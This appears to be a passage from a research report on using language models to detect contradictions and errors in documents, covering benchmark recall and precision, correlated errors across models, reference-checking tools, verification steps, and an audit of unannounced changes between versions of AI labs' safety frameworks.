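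On astrophysics, Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors, compared with 61.3% for GPT-5.5 using a 978-line prompt that contained Skepthical's instructions. On machine learning, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 81.1% to 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A shorter version of the prompt raised GPT-5.5's astrophysics score to 68.9%, which removed most of Skepthical's advantage. Skepthical also uses models from three companies, so some of that advantage may have come from combining them.

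Dividing the work into stages helped most clearly with astrophysics citations. Skepthical caught 46.7% of the errors in statements about other papers, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical has a required step that downloads the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but it never did. An auditor who wants a model to compare a company's report with its earlier policies should probably make opening those policies a required step.

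| Test | Errors | Best result with one prompt | Other procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 natural | 18% (o3) | 38% (four passes) |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 natural | 55% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90% (PAT) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted in 24 papers | 60% (GPT-5.5) | 72% (OpenAIReview); 83% (OpenAIReview with six models) |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 93% (all systems pooled) |
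| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 69% (GPT-5.5) | 71% (Skepthical) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% (GPT-5.5) | 77% (Skepthical) |

The developers of PAT, OpenAIReview and Skepthical each tested their own system. Even so, the results suggest that splitting the work into stages helps most when the model is weak or has to look something up, and that a strong model with a good prompt performs nearly as well as a staged system on short papers. No paper in the November test had more than 20 pages. Many AI labs' system cards are far longer, so a single prompt would probably miss more in them.

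The scores for numerical errors in that test are the most relevant to a consistency audit. These errors included figures that differed between the abstract and the body, and percentages that added up to more than 100. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 79.5% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 91.1% in machine learning.

### How many flags were right

The GPT-5 study gives the best evidence on precision, because people checked the flags. Bianchi and colleagues took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake and examined all 316 flags. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive and the rest minor, like the mismatched step counts.

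To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that they had helped write. The checker found 60.0% of them on average over three runs. It found 66.7% of the errors in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in ordinary text, and 53.8% in cross-references. The 83% and the 60% therefore come from different papers and different kinds of error.

Some false flags came from converting PDFs to text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong. In another paper, the checker misinterpreted a letter that was clearly defined but used in an unusual way. Some correct flags had nothing to do with consistency. For example, the checker flagged a claim that a dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million, a figure that could only have come from the checker's training. An auditor has to check such a flag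 against an outside source, because nothing in the document contradicts the claim.

Zubeldia and colleagues ran each system on clean copies of their papers and had models and programs judge the flags. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of flags that were clearly wrong. It was 2.8% for Skepthical on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning, and it ranged from 3.4% to 22.7% for single models with the long prompt. These figures are probably too favorable because the first step kept only clear-cut flags, ambiguous ones did not count as wrong, and Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags. Even so, mathematical flags were the least reliable kind. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

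### Why the same model scores 12% and 55%

Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors in the SPOT subset, 42 of Litvak's 100, and 11.9% of those in the astrophysics papers. The differences must come from the tests, since the model was the same each time.

One cause is the prompt. The score of 11.9% came from a one-sentence request to write a referee report. With the 978-line prompt, Gemini found 37.3%. The long prompt also raised Claude Code's score from 28.8% to 61.0% on the same papers, with the same model and tools. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers when given the long prompt, but with the short one it read each PDF and answered without running any. A request for a general review also invites comments on style and significance, which leave less attention and space for finding and reporting errors.

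The results also depend on which errors are used. Natural errors in these tests are ones that somebody noticed and thought worth correcting, so they may be more conspicuous than those still undiscovered. The corrections may also be in newer models' training data. The tester decides how hard planted errors are to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found practically every error, and he replaced it with a harder one.

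Models scored low on *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test made of errors selected because models had trouble finding them. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages of machine-learning papers to undermine a central claim, then discarded any error found by the model that wrote it. GPT-5 proposed 9,154 errors, and 468 passed this and the other filters. The final test had 713 altered papers with one planted error each, and some papers appeared twice, once with an error from each model.

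*FLAWS* also shows how limiting the number of flags affects recall. Each model ranked up to ten suspect passages. GPT-5's first choice contained the error in 9.0% of cases, its first three in 19.2%, and all ten in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually stopped after about four, so allowing it ten made little difference, and it reached 19.8%. Differences in recall between models therefore partly reflect how many passages each one flags. The marking was also lenient, because a model only had to identify an affected passage, not explain the error.

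Models also read figures unreliably. In SPOT, o3 found none of the duplicated images, whereas the weaker GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of them in four runs. On the 48 errors that did not depend on figures, adding the images raised o3's recall from 25.7% to 34.6% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 8.4% to 0.5%. If a lab reports its results mainly in charts, an auditor would do better to obtain the underlying numbers than to rely on a model to read the charts.

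### Old models and new ones

An August 2026 experiment suggests that language models are still very bad at finding contradictions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and left the contradicting evidence in place. In one example, the abstract gave a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave 2.25. Two open-weight models found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review. They found 22.2% when the prompt told them to compare the abstract with the results, and the text with the figures and tables.

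The models in Alharbi's test were already old when the study appeared. Pixtral-Large-2411, judging by its name, dates from November 2024. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had already been tested in the SPOT study of May 2025, where it found 0.4% of the errors. In Alharbi's test, Qwen found about 1% of the numerical contradictions from text alone, and Pixtral found 36%. In the November study, GPT-5.5 found 80.0% of numerical errors when prompted only with the one-sentence request for a referee report. The errors differed between the studies, but a gap that wide is probably due mainly to the newer model.

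Alharbi's results on figures and prompts may hold true longer than the overall score. Adding figures lowered the detection rate, and about half the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received. The instruction to cross-check adds only one sentence to the prompt, so there is little reason to leave it out.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest models in these full-document tests, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests two of these, Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a narrower task that requires judgement but no search. Each model saw two nearly identical plans for an experiment, one from a published paper and one with a planted flaw, and had to choose the sounder plan. The flaw typically changed about 2% of the text. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a model got credit only if it chose correctly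 both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the items it agreed to answer. The older Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each ordering of a pair was scored separately, but only 43% when it had to be right in both. In one case, a model called a flawed step a "red flag" in one order and praised it in the other. The researchers had removed the easiest items, and they estimate that 14% of the rest were invalid, so the scores understate what the models can do. Still, a model may find the right passage and misjudge it. When a flag depends on comparing two passages, it is worth asking the model again with their order reversed.

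### Who checks the flags

Google offered PAT free to authors before the submission deadlines of two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers, and 857 authors answered a survey.

| | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found it very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
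| Found its feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Said it found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

At ICML, 31% also ran new experiments because of the review. One author thanked PAT for finding a simple bug that had "evaded us for months" and required seven or eight pages of changes.

More than nine in ten authors who answered the survey found the tool helpful, although over a third did not find its feedback mostly grounded. Both can be true because authors know their own papers and can dismiss a false flag quickly, and finding one real error before publication makes up for reading many false flags. An outsider auditing a company has to investigate each flag, and may wrongly accuse the company because of a false one. The survey probably over-represents satisfied users, since most authors did not answer. The pilots used an older model,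 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the answers may not apply to the version that found 26 of the 29 SPOT errors.

The most common complaints were that PAT relied on outdated knowledge or invented dates, misread PDFs, and wrongly declared proofs incorrect. Jayaram and colleagues say they have addressed the first two with better search and PDF processing, and are still working on the third.

Users of OpenAIReview had similar complaints. They voted on only 2.5% of its comments, casting 407 positive and 283 negative votes. A model that sorted the negative votes attributed 38.5% to false flags and 17.3% to trivial points.

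Running a checker costs little by comparison. Bianchi and colleagues paid less than $0.50 per paper, and GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about $0.30. Two projects have tried to take advantage of these low costs by checking the literature in bulk. The Black Spatula Project had analysed about 500 papers when heise online reported on it in 2025. YesNoError had gone through more than 37,000 in two months. It runs several agents on each paper, each looking for a particular kind of error, and merges their results.

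People had not yet checked most of YesNoError's flags, and the project planned to pay reviewers in cryptocurrency. Steve Newman, who founded the Black Spatula Project, called finding experts its biggest bottleneck. At the GPT-5 checker's rate of 4.7 flags per paper, 37,000 papers would produce more than 170,000 flags.

In August 2026, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* reported that AI agents were proving good at finding errors in decades-old papers and in reference databases.

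## Separating real contradictions from false alarms

As statcheck's results showed, a checker that rarely makes mistakes can still raise many false flags when real errors are rare. An auditor can estimate in advance how many flags will be false. Further checks can then remove many of these, if they do not make the same mistakes as the first check.

### How rare contradictions lower precision

Suppose a report contains N claims and the base rate is b, so that bN claims are contradictory and (1 − b)N are sound. If a checker's recall is r, it raises rbN true flags. If its false-positive rate is f, it raises f(1 − b)N false ones. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

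precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

Take a report with 400 claims, 8 of them contradictory, which is a base rate of 2%. A checker with 80% recall and a 3% false-positive rate would raise, on average:

0.80 × 8 = 6.4 true flags

0.03 × 392 ≈ 11.8 false flags

Precision is 6.4 out of 18.2, or 35%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 62%. Even then, if the checker's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that all 392 sound claims pass is only 0.99³⁹², or about 2%. An auditor who published flags unchecked would therefore wrongly accuse almost every institution of at least one contradiction.

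Some studies give the false-positive rate per document rather than per claim. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o, an old model, wrongly flagged 28% to 30% of documents that contained no planted contradiction. If each document held 100 claims, that would correspond to about 0.4% per claim, well below 3%.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, calculated precision for real checkers. They tested whether language models could tell genuine references from ones with invented or altered details. Except for a simple program that looked up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, the checkers in this table worked without any database:

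| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 23.6% |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 9.7% |

At a 2% base rate, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be wrong. The DOI lookup had the lowest false-positive rate but not the highest precision, because it caught so few bad references. The ranking depends on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which is easier to see if the formula gives the number of true flags for each false one:

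true flags per false flag = [b / (1 − b)] × [r / f]

The base rate appears only in the first bracket, so changing it changes every checker's precision but not how the checkers rank. In the example with 400 claims, the ratio of true flags to false ones is (8/392) × (0.80/0.03), or about 0.54.

### Why the second check must be independent

A second check multiplies the ratio of true to false flags by the share of true flags it keeps, divided by the share of false flags it keeps. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones, about 5.8 true flags and 2.4 false ones remain, and precision rises from 35% to 71%. If it makes many of the same mistakes as the first check and so keeps 70% of the false flags, about 8.2 false flags remain, and precision reaches only 41%. In both cases, the second check discards a tenth of the true flags, so overall recall falls from 80% to 72%.

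Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is limited evidence that a flagged contradiction is real. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and their most common answer counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, though independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of the mistakes on those pairs, a model reported a contradiction where people had found none. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

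Kohli expresses this overlap as a number of effective votes. If k models make errors with an average correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, then

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 amount to about 2.2 independent votes. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of the overlap, because the nine models amounted to only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

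Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two chatbot responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Together, their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies did not help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of Google's Gemini models were with one another.

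Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so an auditor should not add weak models merely because their mistakes differ. Pooling flags from several models still helps find more errors, as Litvak's test showed, but agreement between the models is only weak evidence that a flag is right. Repeating the original search is no better as a check, and, as Jayaram and colleagues argued, it gives someone more flags to read.

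A second check is more useful if it draws on information that the first one lacked. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel policies and 50 in a university's. A quick first pass compared clauses and kept any pairs that might conflict. GPT-5.1 then judged each pair, either from the two clauses alone or with up to five surrounding clauses on either side of each.

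| Documents | Stage | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | First pass | 92 | 214 | 30% |
| | Second check, two clauses alone | 81 | 29 | 74% |
| | Second check, with surrounding text | 76 | 5 | 94% |
| University | First pass | 50 | 506 | 9% |
| | Second check, two clauses alone | 43 | 29 | 60% |
| | Second check, with surrounding text | 43 | 6 | 88% |

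In the local government's policies, the second check with surrounding text kept 83% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, which is much better than the 90% and 20% in the example above. When Phi-4, a small model, was given only the clauses, its second check was useless because it kept all 306 flags from the first pass. With the surrounding text, it kept 65 true flags and 9 false ones.

The precision figures would be lower on ordinary documents, which contain far fewer contradictions than the test documents. Sami and colleagues also excluded any flag that paired a planted clause with an unrelated one. The number of contradictions and this exclusion affect the comparison between the two versions of the second check much less, because both versions judged the same pairs.

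### Innocent explanations

Sami and colleagues count two rules as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. A leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff do not conflict, because nobody is subject to both. The most common false alarms in their test came from a general rule followed by its exception in the next clause.

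Similarly, factual claims conflict only if they describe the same thing, at the same time, measured in the same way. The following table gives invented examples of claims that seem to conflict but do not.

| Explanation | Apparent contradiction | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Five shares are 21%, 21%, 21%, 21% and 17%, which add up to 101% | The unrounded figures, or a calculation of how far rounding can move the total |
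| Different samples | The summary gives a pass rate of 62% and the appendix gives 58%, because the summary leaves out tasks that crashed | The number of tasks behind each rate |
| Changed definition | "Serious incidents" rise from 3 to 11 after the company starts counting near misses | The definition in force on each date |
| Different model versions | A model refuses 97% of harmful requests in one chapter and 91% in another, which tested an earlier version | The version and date of each test |
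| Exception or limited scope | A policy requires tests before every release, but a later clause exempts internal releases | The neighbouring clauses and the section on scope |
| Redaction | The text mentions four incidents but describes three | A mark where the text was removed, or an answer from the company |
| Faulty extraction | The page has 10⁵ and the extracted text has 105 | The original page |

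Flags that might come from rounding or faulty extraction are the easiest to settle, because the auditor needs only the document and some arithmetic. Flags that might come from redaction are the hardest for an outsider, who may have no way to learn what is missing. The auditor should leave these unresolved rather than count them as contradictions or false alarms.

A possible explanation may also be missing from the document. If a company reports two pass rates and never mentions that it tested two versions of the model, the auditor can't assume that it did. The auditor can fairly conclude that the report doesn't explain the difference, which may be worth telling the company even if both figures turn out to be right.

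Contradictions that experts have confirmed can still be open to argument. Besides the contradictions they had planted, Sami and colleagues found and confirmed three real ones in the university's regulations and two in the US Defense Department's civilian personnel policies. In one, two university policies name different forms for the same discrimination report, which is hard to read as consistent. In another, a regulation bars pay increases for employees who are not "in pay status" but grants people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed. Someone could read this as consistent, since an employee who has returned is in pay status again.

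### From a flag to a finding

An auditor can check a flag in five steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. In the first step, the checker must quote both passages word for word and say where they are. This exposes flags that are not about consistency, because a checker that relies on outside knowledge, or objects to something the document leaves out, will have only one passage to quote. This step does not show that the quotations are accurate.

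A program can check this by searching the file for each quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested models' quotations from medical guidelines, used three levels of matching. An exact match requires every character to be the same. A normalized match ignores differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and the style of quotation marks. An elided match allows an ellipsis if the remaining fragments appear in the right order.

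A model may have copied a quotation accurately even when a program can't find it in the source. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), a program searched a database of species descriptions for 5.4 million quotations and found 90.1% of them exactly. About 246,000 of the missing quotations came from a part of the database that the program did not search. Others failed to match because the database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash.

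Looser matching avoids such failures but is risky when one word can make or remove a contradiction. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether research is new, compares a quotation with its source using the ratio 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and punctuation marks and T is the total number in both texts. If a model adds "not" when quoting a ten-word sentence, the ratio is still 20/21, or 95%, even though the meaning is reversed. An ellipsis can also omit the exception that reconciles two rules. A consistency audit should therefore use exact or normalized matches, and someone should read whatever an ellipsis leaves out. OpenNovelty's rule for unverified quotations is worth copying, however. If the system can't verify the quotation supporting a finding that an idea is not new, it automatically withdraws the finding.

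Matching can't detect when the checker has misunderstood an accurate quotation. If the disagreement is about numbers, the next step is to recompute them in code, allowing for rounding as statcheck does. Rounding can move the total of five whole-number percentages by up to 2.5 points, so a total of 101% isn't a contradiction but 104% is. Recomputing will catch arithmetic errors, including the checker's own, but it won't show whether the checker chose the right numbers. Choosing them was the main difficulty when Pleunes tried to automate the GRIM test.

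The auditor can then ask a model, in a new session, for the most plausible reading under which both passages are true. The model should receive the surrounding text and the document's definitions. This step can catch false alarms caused by exceptions, different samples or changed definitions, if the document mentions them. But a model may also explain away a real contradiction. GPT-5.1 missed 24 of the contradictions planted in the local government's policies. In 16 of those cases, the first pass had found the contradiction but the second check rejected it, usually on the grounds that the two clauses covered different situations.

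When Sami and colleagues let the second checker use tools to search for more text, its best F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.69. They suggest that the extra text gave the model unrelated material it could use to explain away the conflict. Requiring the model to quote the words that support a reading in which the claims are consistent should reduce this risk, though they did not test that rule.

Finally, a person marks the flag as right, wrong or unresolved. They can recognise a convention of the field, notice a garbled table, or ask the institution. But they can't judge a contradiction that no checker flagged. Two people may also judge the same flag differently, which is why a study of safety frameworks, described in the next section, measured how far its coders agreed. And a person may be inclined to accept a verdict that a model has already drafted. Having two people separately judge a sample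 of flags, without seeing any draft, would show how much the results depend on who judges them.

### What reference checkers got wrong

A program that checks references can raise a false alarm if it takes a missing record as evidence of a false claim. The program extracts a reference's title, authors and identifier from a paper and searches a database for a matching publication. If it finds none, the reference may be invented, but the program may also have misread it or searched in the wrong place.

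*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program of the same name that checks a manuscript's references and internal consistency. Samsonau planted 68 errors in real papers, and the program found 67 of them without a false flag. It then produced 1,755 findings on 27 papers, or 65 per paper. Claude Sonnet rated 379 of the top findings: 14% were true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Even if every uncertain finding were correct, precision among these would be only 40%.

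The two results differ because they come from different checks. The planted errors were citations with no entry in the bibliography and cross-references with no target, which a fixed program can detect by comparing labels. On real papers, 1,334 of the 1,755 findings were references that the program could not find in any database. Many came from PDFs and had no DOI, so the program searched by title, and the search failed or returned the wrong paper. Samsonau has since replaced the title search but gives no new precision figure for real papers. No person checked Claude's verdicts, so the 60% is only an estimate.

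Other reference checkers have similar trouble. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had a problem. The rates below come from their counts, and the last column applies the formula above to a base rate of 2%.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 2% base rate |
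|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% | 3.8% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% | 3.8% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% | 4.4% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% | 1.9% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% | 3.8% |

Precision was about a half, but nearly a third of the references in the test were bad. With a more realistic share of bad references, at least 19 flags in 20 would be wrong. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad references, so its flags didn't help find the bad ones. It was built for papers in one particular format, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The test was also small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document.

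Kim and colleagues isolated one cause of such false flags by looking up the same references in three databases and changing only the rule for raising a flag. When a single missing record was enough, the program caught 83.5% of the bad references but also flagged 72.9% of the good ones. When the record had to be missing from all three databases, it flagged only 4.9% of the good references but caught only 25.1% of the bad ones. Their own program, bibtex-updater, also checks for details that contradict a record, such as the wrong authors. It caught 82.0% of the bad references and flagged 5.1% of the good ones, though they developed it alongside the test, which probably improved its results.

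The program was then combined with a language model. The program classified the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones, about a fifth of the total, to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised recall to 99.0% and kept the false-positive rate at 3.7%. When a similar model could instead use the program freely on every reference, recall was equally high but the false-positive rate was 43.1%.

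In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing publication. A reader asked how that figure related to the paper's own breakdown of the failures, which led İlter to repeat the audit. He withdrew the result that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026).

The original program read the citations from PDFs and often lost the spaces between words. It ran identifiers together with the text that followed, found no match for the combined string, and recorded the citation as invented. İlter traced 731 of the program's 939 "phantoms" to references in the authors' source files, and none was a fabrication. The other 208 matched no reference and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

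The program also missed the real fabrications. İlter found 13 among 9,012 references (0.14%) by reading the source files. Nine were in papers that the original program had recorded as having no errors, although it had extracted no citations from them. Most of the 13 fabrications combined details of real publications with invented authors or altered titles, and two carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted. An automatic comparison of authors caught only two of the nine fabrications of this mixed kind, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

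İlter's new audit distinguishes "not found" (every search worked and returned nothing) from "not checked" (a search failed or the text was unreadable). An auditor of an AI company needs the same distinction. If a report cites a test log that the auditor can't open, the auditor should record the claim as unchecked rather than contradicted.

Auditors also need to define an error before they count flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found 30 fabricated references, but most of the suspicious ones were ordinary slips or valid variants. Kim and colleagues found that the best checker depends on the definition. Their combined system ranked first when citing a real publication with the wrong details counted as an error, but bibtex-updater alone ranked first when flagging such a citation counted as a false accusation.

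### Testing an auditor before use

Users should test an AI auditor on documents like the ones it will read before they rely on it. The test should include planted errors, natural errors and clean documents, because no single type is enough to measure both realistic recall and the false-positive rate.

Planted errors can be too easy to find, as sciwrite-lint's result shows. Sami and colleagues set quotas for seven types of contradiction, including changed numbers, changed deadlines and conflicting authority, and made about half of them subtle. In the local government's policies, recall was 12 to 22 percentage points lower on subtle contradictions than on obvious ones, and far lower on contradictions between two documents than on those within one. An auditor who will compare a company's safety framework with its system cards should therefore plant many contradictions between documents.

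To measure recall on natural errors, the tester can give the auditor the uncorrected version of a document and block its web access. Natural errors are more realistic than planted ones but scarce, so testers should report recall on the two separately.

Testing an agent on documents assumed to be clean gives its false-positive rate, but some of its flags may be right, as in Dong's studies, so someone should check each one. Sami and colleagues at first scored three of the real contradictions they found as false positives. Conversely, Kim and colleagues discovered that 27 references they had labelled as faulty were genuine.

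The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the auditor finds 120 of 150 planted errors, a recall of 80%. The Wilson interval, which İlter also used, gives the range of true rates that are compatible with such a result. With p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formula is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for this 80% recall is about 73% to 86%. Finding 24 of 30 errors would give the same recall, but the interval would be wider, at 63% to 90%.

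If the auditor raises no false flag on 300 clean claims, its false-positive rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate f at which 300 correct decisions in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 1%

As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean claims, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean claims without a false flag. An auditor that passed a test with a 1% limit would still need a person to adjudicate its flags. If its true recall were 73% and its true false-positive rate 1%, precision on the report with 400 claims would be only 60%.

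Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. Claims from the same document often aren't, since one unusual convention can cause a whole series of false flags, as it did in Schmidt's papers. Kohli's formula for effective votes gives a rough correction. If the 300 clean claims come from 10 documents with 30 claims each, and the correlation between mistakes in the same document is 0.1, they are worth about 77 independent claims:

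300 / [1 + (29 × 0.1)] ≈ 77

The upper limit on the false-positive rate then rises from 1% to about 4%. Taking a few claims from each of many documents is better than taking many claims from a few documents.

Acceptable error rates should depend on how the flags will be used. Kim and colleagues recommend a low false-positive rate when reviewers have little time, and high recall when missing an error would have serious consequences and people will check every flag. An auditor of catastrophic-risk reports might reasonably accept 20 false flags to find one serious contradiction, as long as nobody publishes the flags before checking them.

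A result applies only to the model, prompt and settings tested. In the reference test, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, although the model's name had not changed. Users should therefore keep the test documents and repeat the test periodically, as well as whenever they change the prompt or the provider updates the model.

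## Comparing successive versions of an AI lab's safety framework

AI labs often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. An auditor can check whether a lab's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, matches what changed in the text. If the account leaves out a weakened commitment, readers who rely on it will believe that the old commitment still holds. A difference between two versions is not in itself a contradiction, because a lab may have good reasons to change a policy.

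Zhu made the first systematic check of this kind, using a language model for much of the reading. The audit covers the twelve companies that published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at the summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

### From saved files to coded changes

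Zhu first collected every public version of each framework and whatever the company had published about its changes. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive. Zhu also recorded each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if a single character changes. Other people can use the hash to confirm that they are comparing the same text.

This precaution was useful because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed typing or formatting errors, but one contained two material changes. By late March 2025 Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what its framework covered, so the framework no longer covered models that only equal the most capable ones.

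A different hash shows only that the file has changed, and even comparing the extracted text can mislead. In July 2026 an automated policy tracker recorded a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026), which withdrew the record in October, reports that the tracker's program had read page titles, navigation and link labels as part of the document. The policy's text was the same in both copies.

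The next step was to split each framework into commitments, which are statements that bind the company to a practice with any degree of force, from "must" to "may". Zhu counted plain descriptions of current practice ("we test every model") as the strongest kind of commitment, because the present tense in a policy describes what the company will keep doing.

The model then looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and gave it one of five codes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Commitments with no earlier counterpart counted as added. A change was material if it affected the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strongly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Some rules drew fine distinctions, such as treating the removal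 of an item from a list as material if the list began with "including" but not if it began with "for example".

Finally, the model compared each material change with the company's account of the revision to judge whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The table gives an example of each answer.

| Company | Change | Company's account | Code |
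|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A rule against releasing high-risk models became a rule allowing release once safeguards reduce the risk | "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discussions of how to improve the framework went from every six months to at least every twelve | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
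| OpenAI | A promise to keep enabling external research and government access became an optional clause on outside evaluation | None of the twelve items in the changelog covers it | Silent |

Microsoft's changelog is true, but a reader couldn't tell from "adjusting" that the discussions would become less frequent. Google DeepMind's announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels is also true, but a reader couldn't tell from that word that the company had removed a number from one of them.

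### How many changes the labs left out

Zhu traced twelve revisions in full. For eight of them the company had published an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes: 140 announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent and the lenient version does not:

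strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them, so they have no rate.

Both rates depend on how finely the auditor divides the text. If the auditor splits a section into three commitments and the changelog covers that section in one vague line, the audit can count three unannounced changes. Zhu therefore also counted by section, treating a section as announced if the account identified any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Counting by commitment also gives major and minor commitments equal weight.

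A longer account did not necessarily identify more changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's account of that version ran to more than 14,000 words, but by the strict count 67% of the changes were silent. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates of silent changes (a rank correlation of −0.58), and Zhu concludes that listing changes individually helps. The evidence for this is thin, because there are only eight revisions and the correlation nearly vanishes (−0.13) if the number of items is divided by the number of changes the account had to cover.

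A redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked, is more complete than a version history or changelog. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all marked in the redline. Without it, the version history and changelog would have left two of the five undisclosed on the strict count and one on the lenient count.

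Readers can still miss a redline or misjudge what it contains. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had abandoned an early promise about its future safety standards. The outlet later added that Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it. A redline also marks a spelling correction the same way as a broken promise. Six of the 15 marked passages in version 3.1 were editorial, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five material changes.

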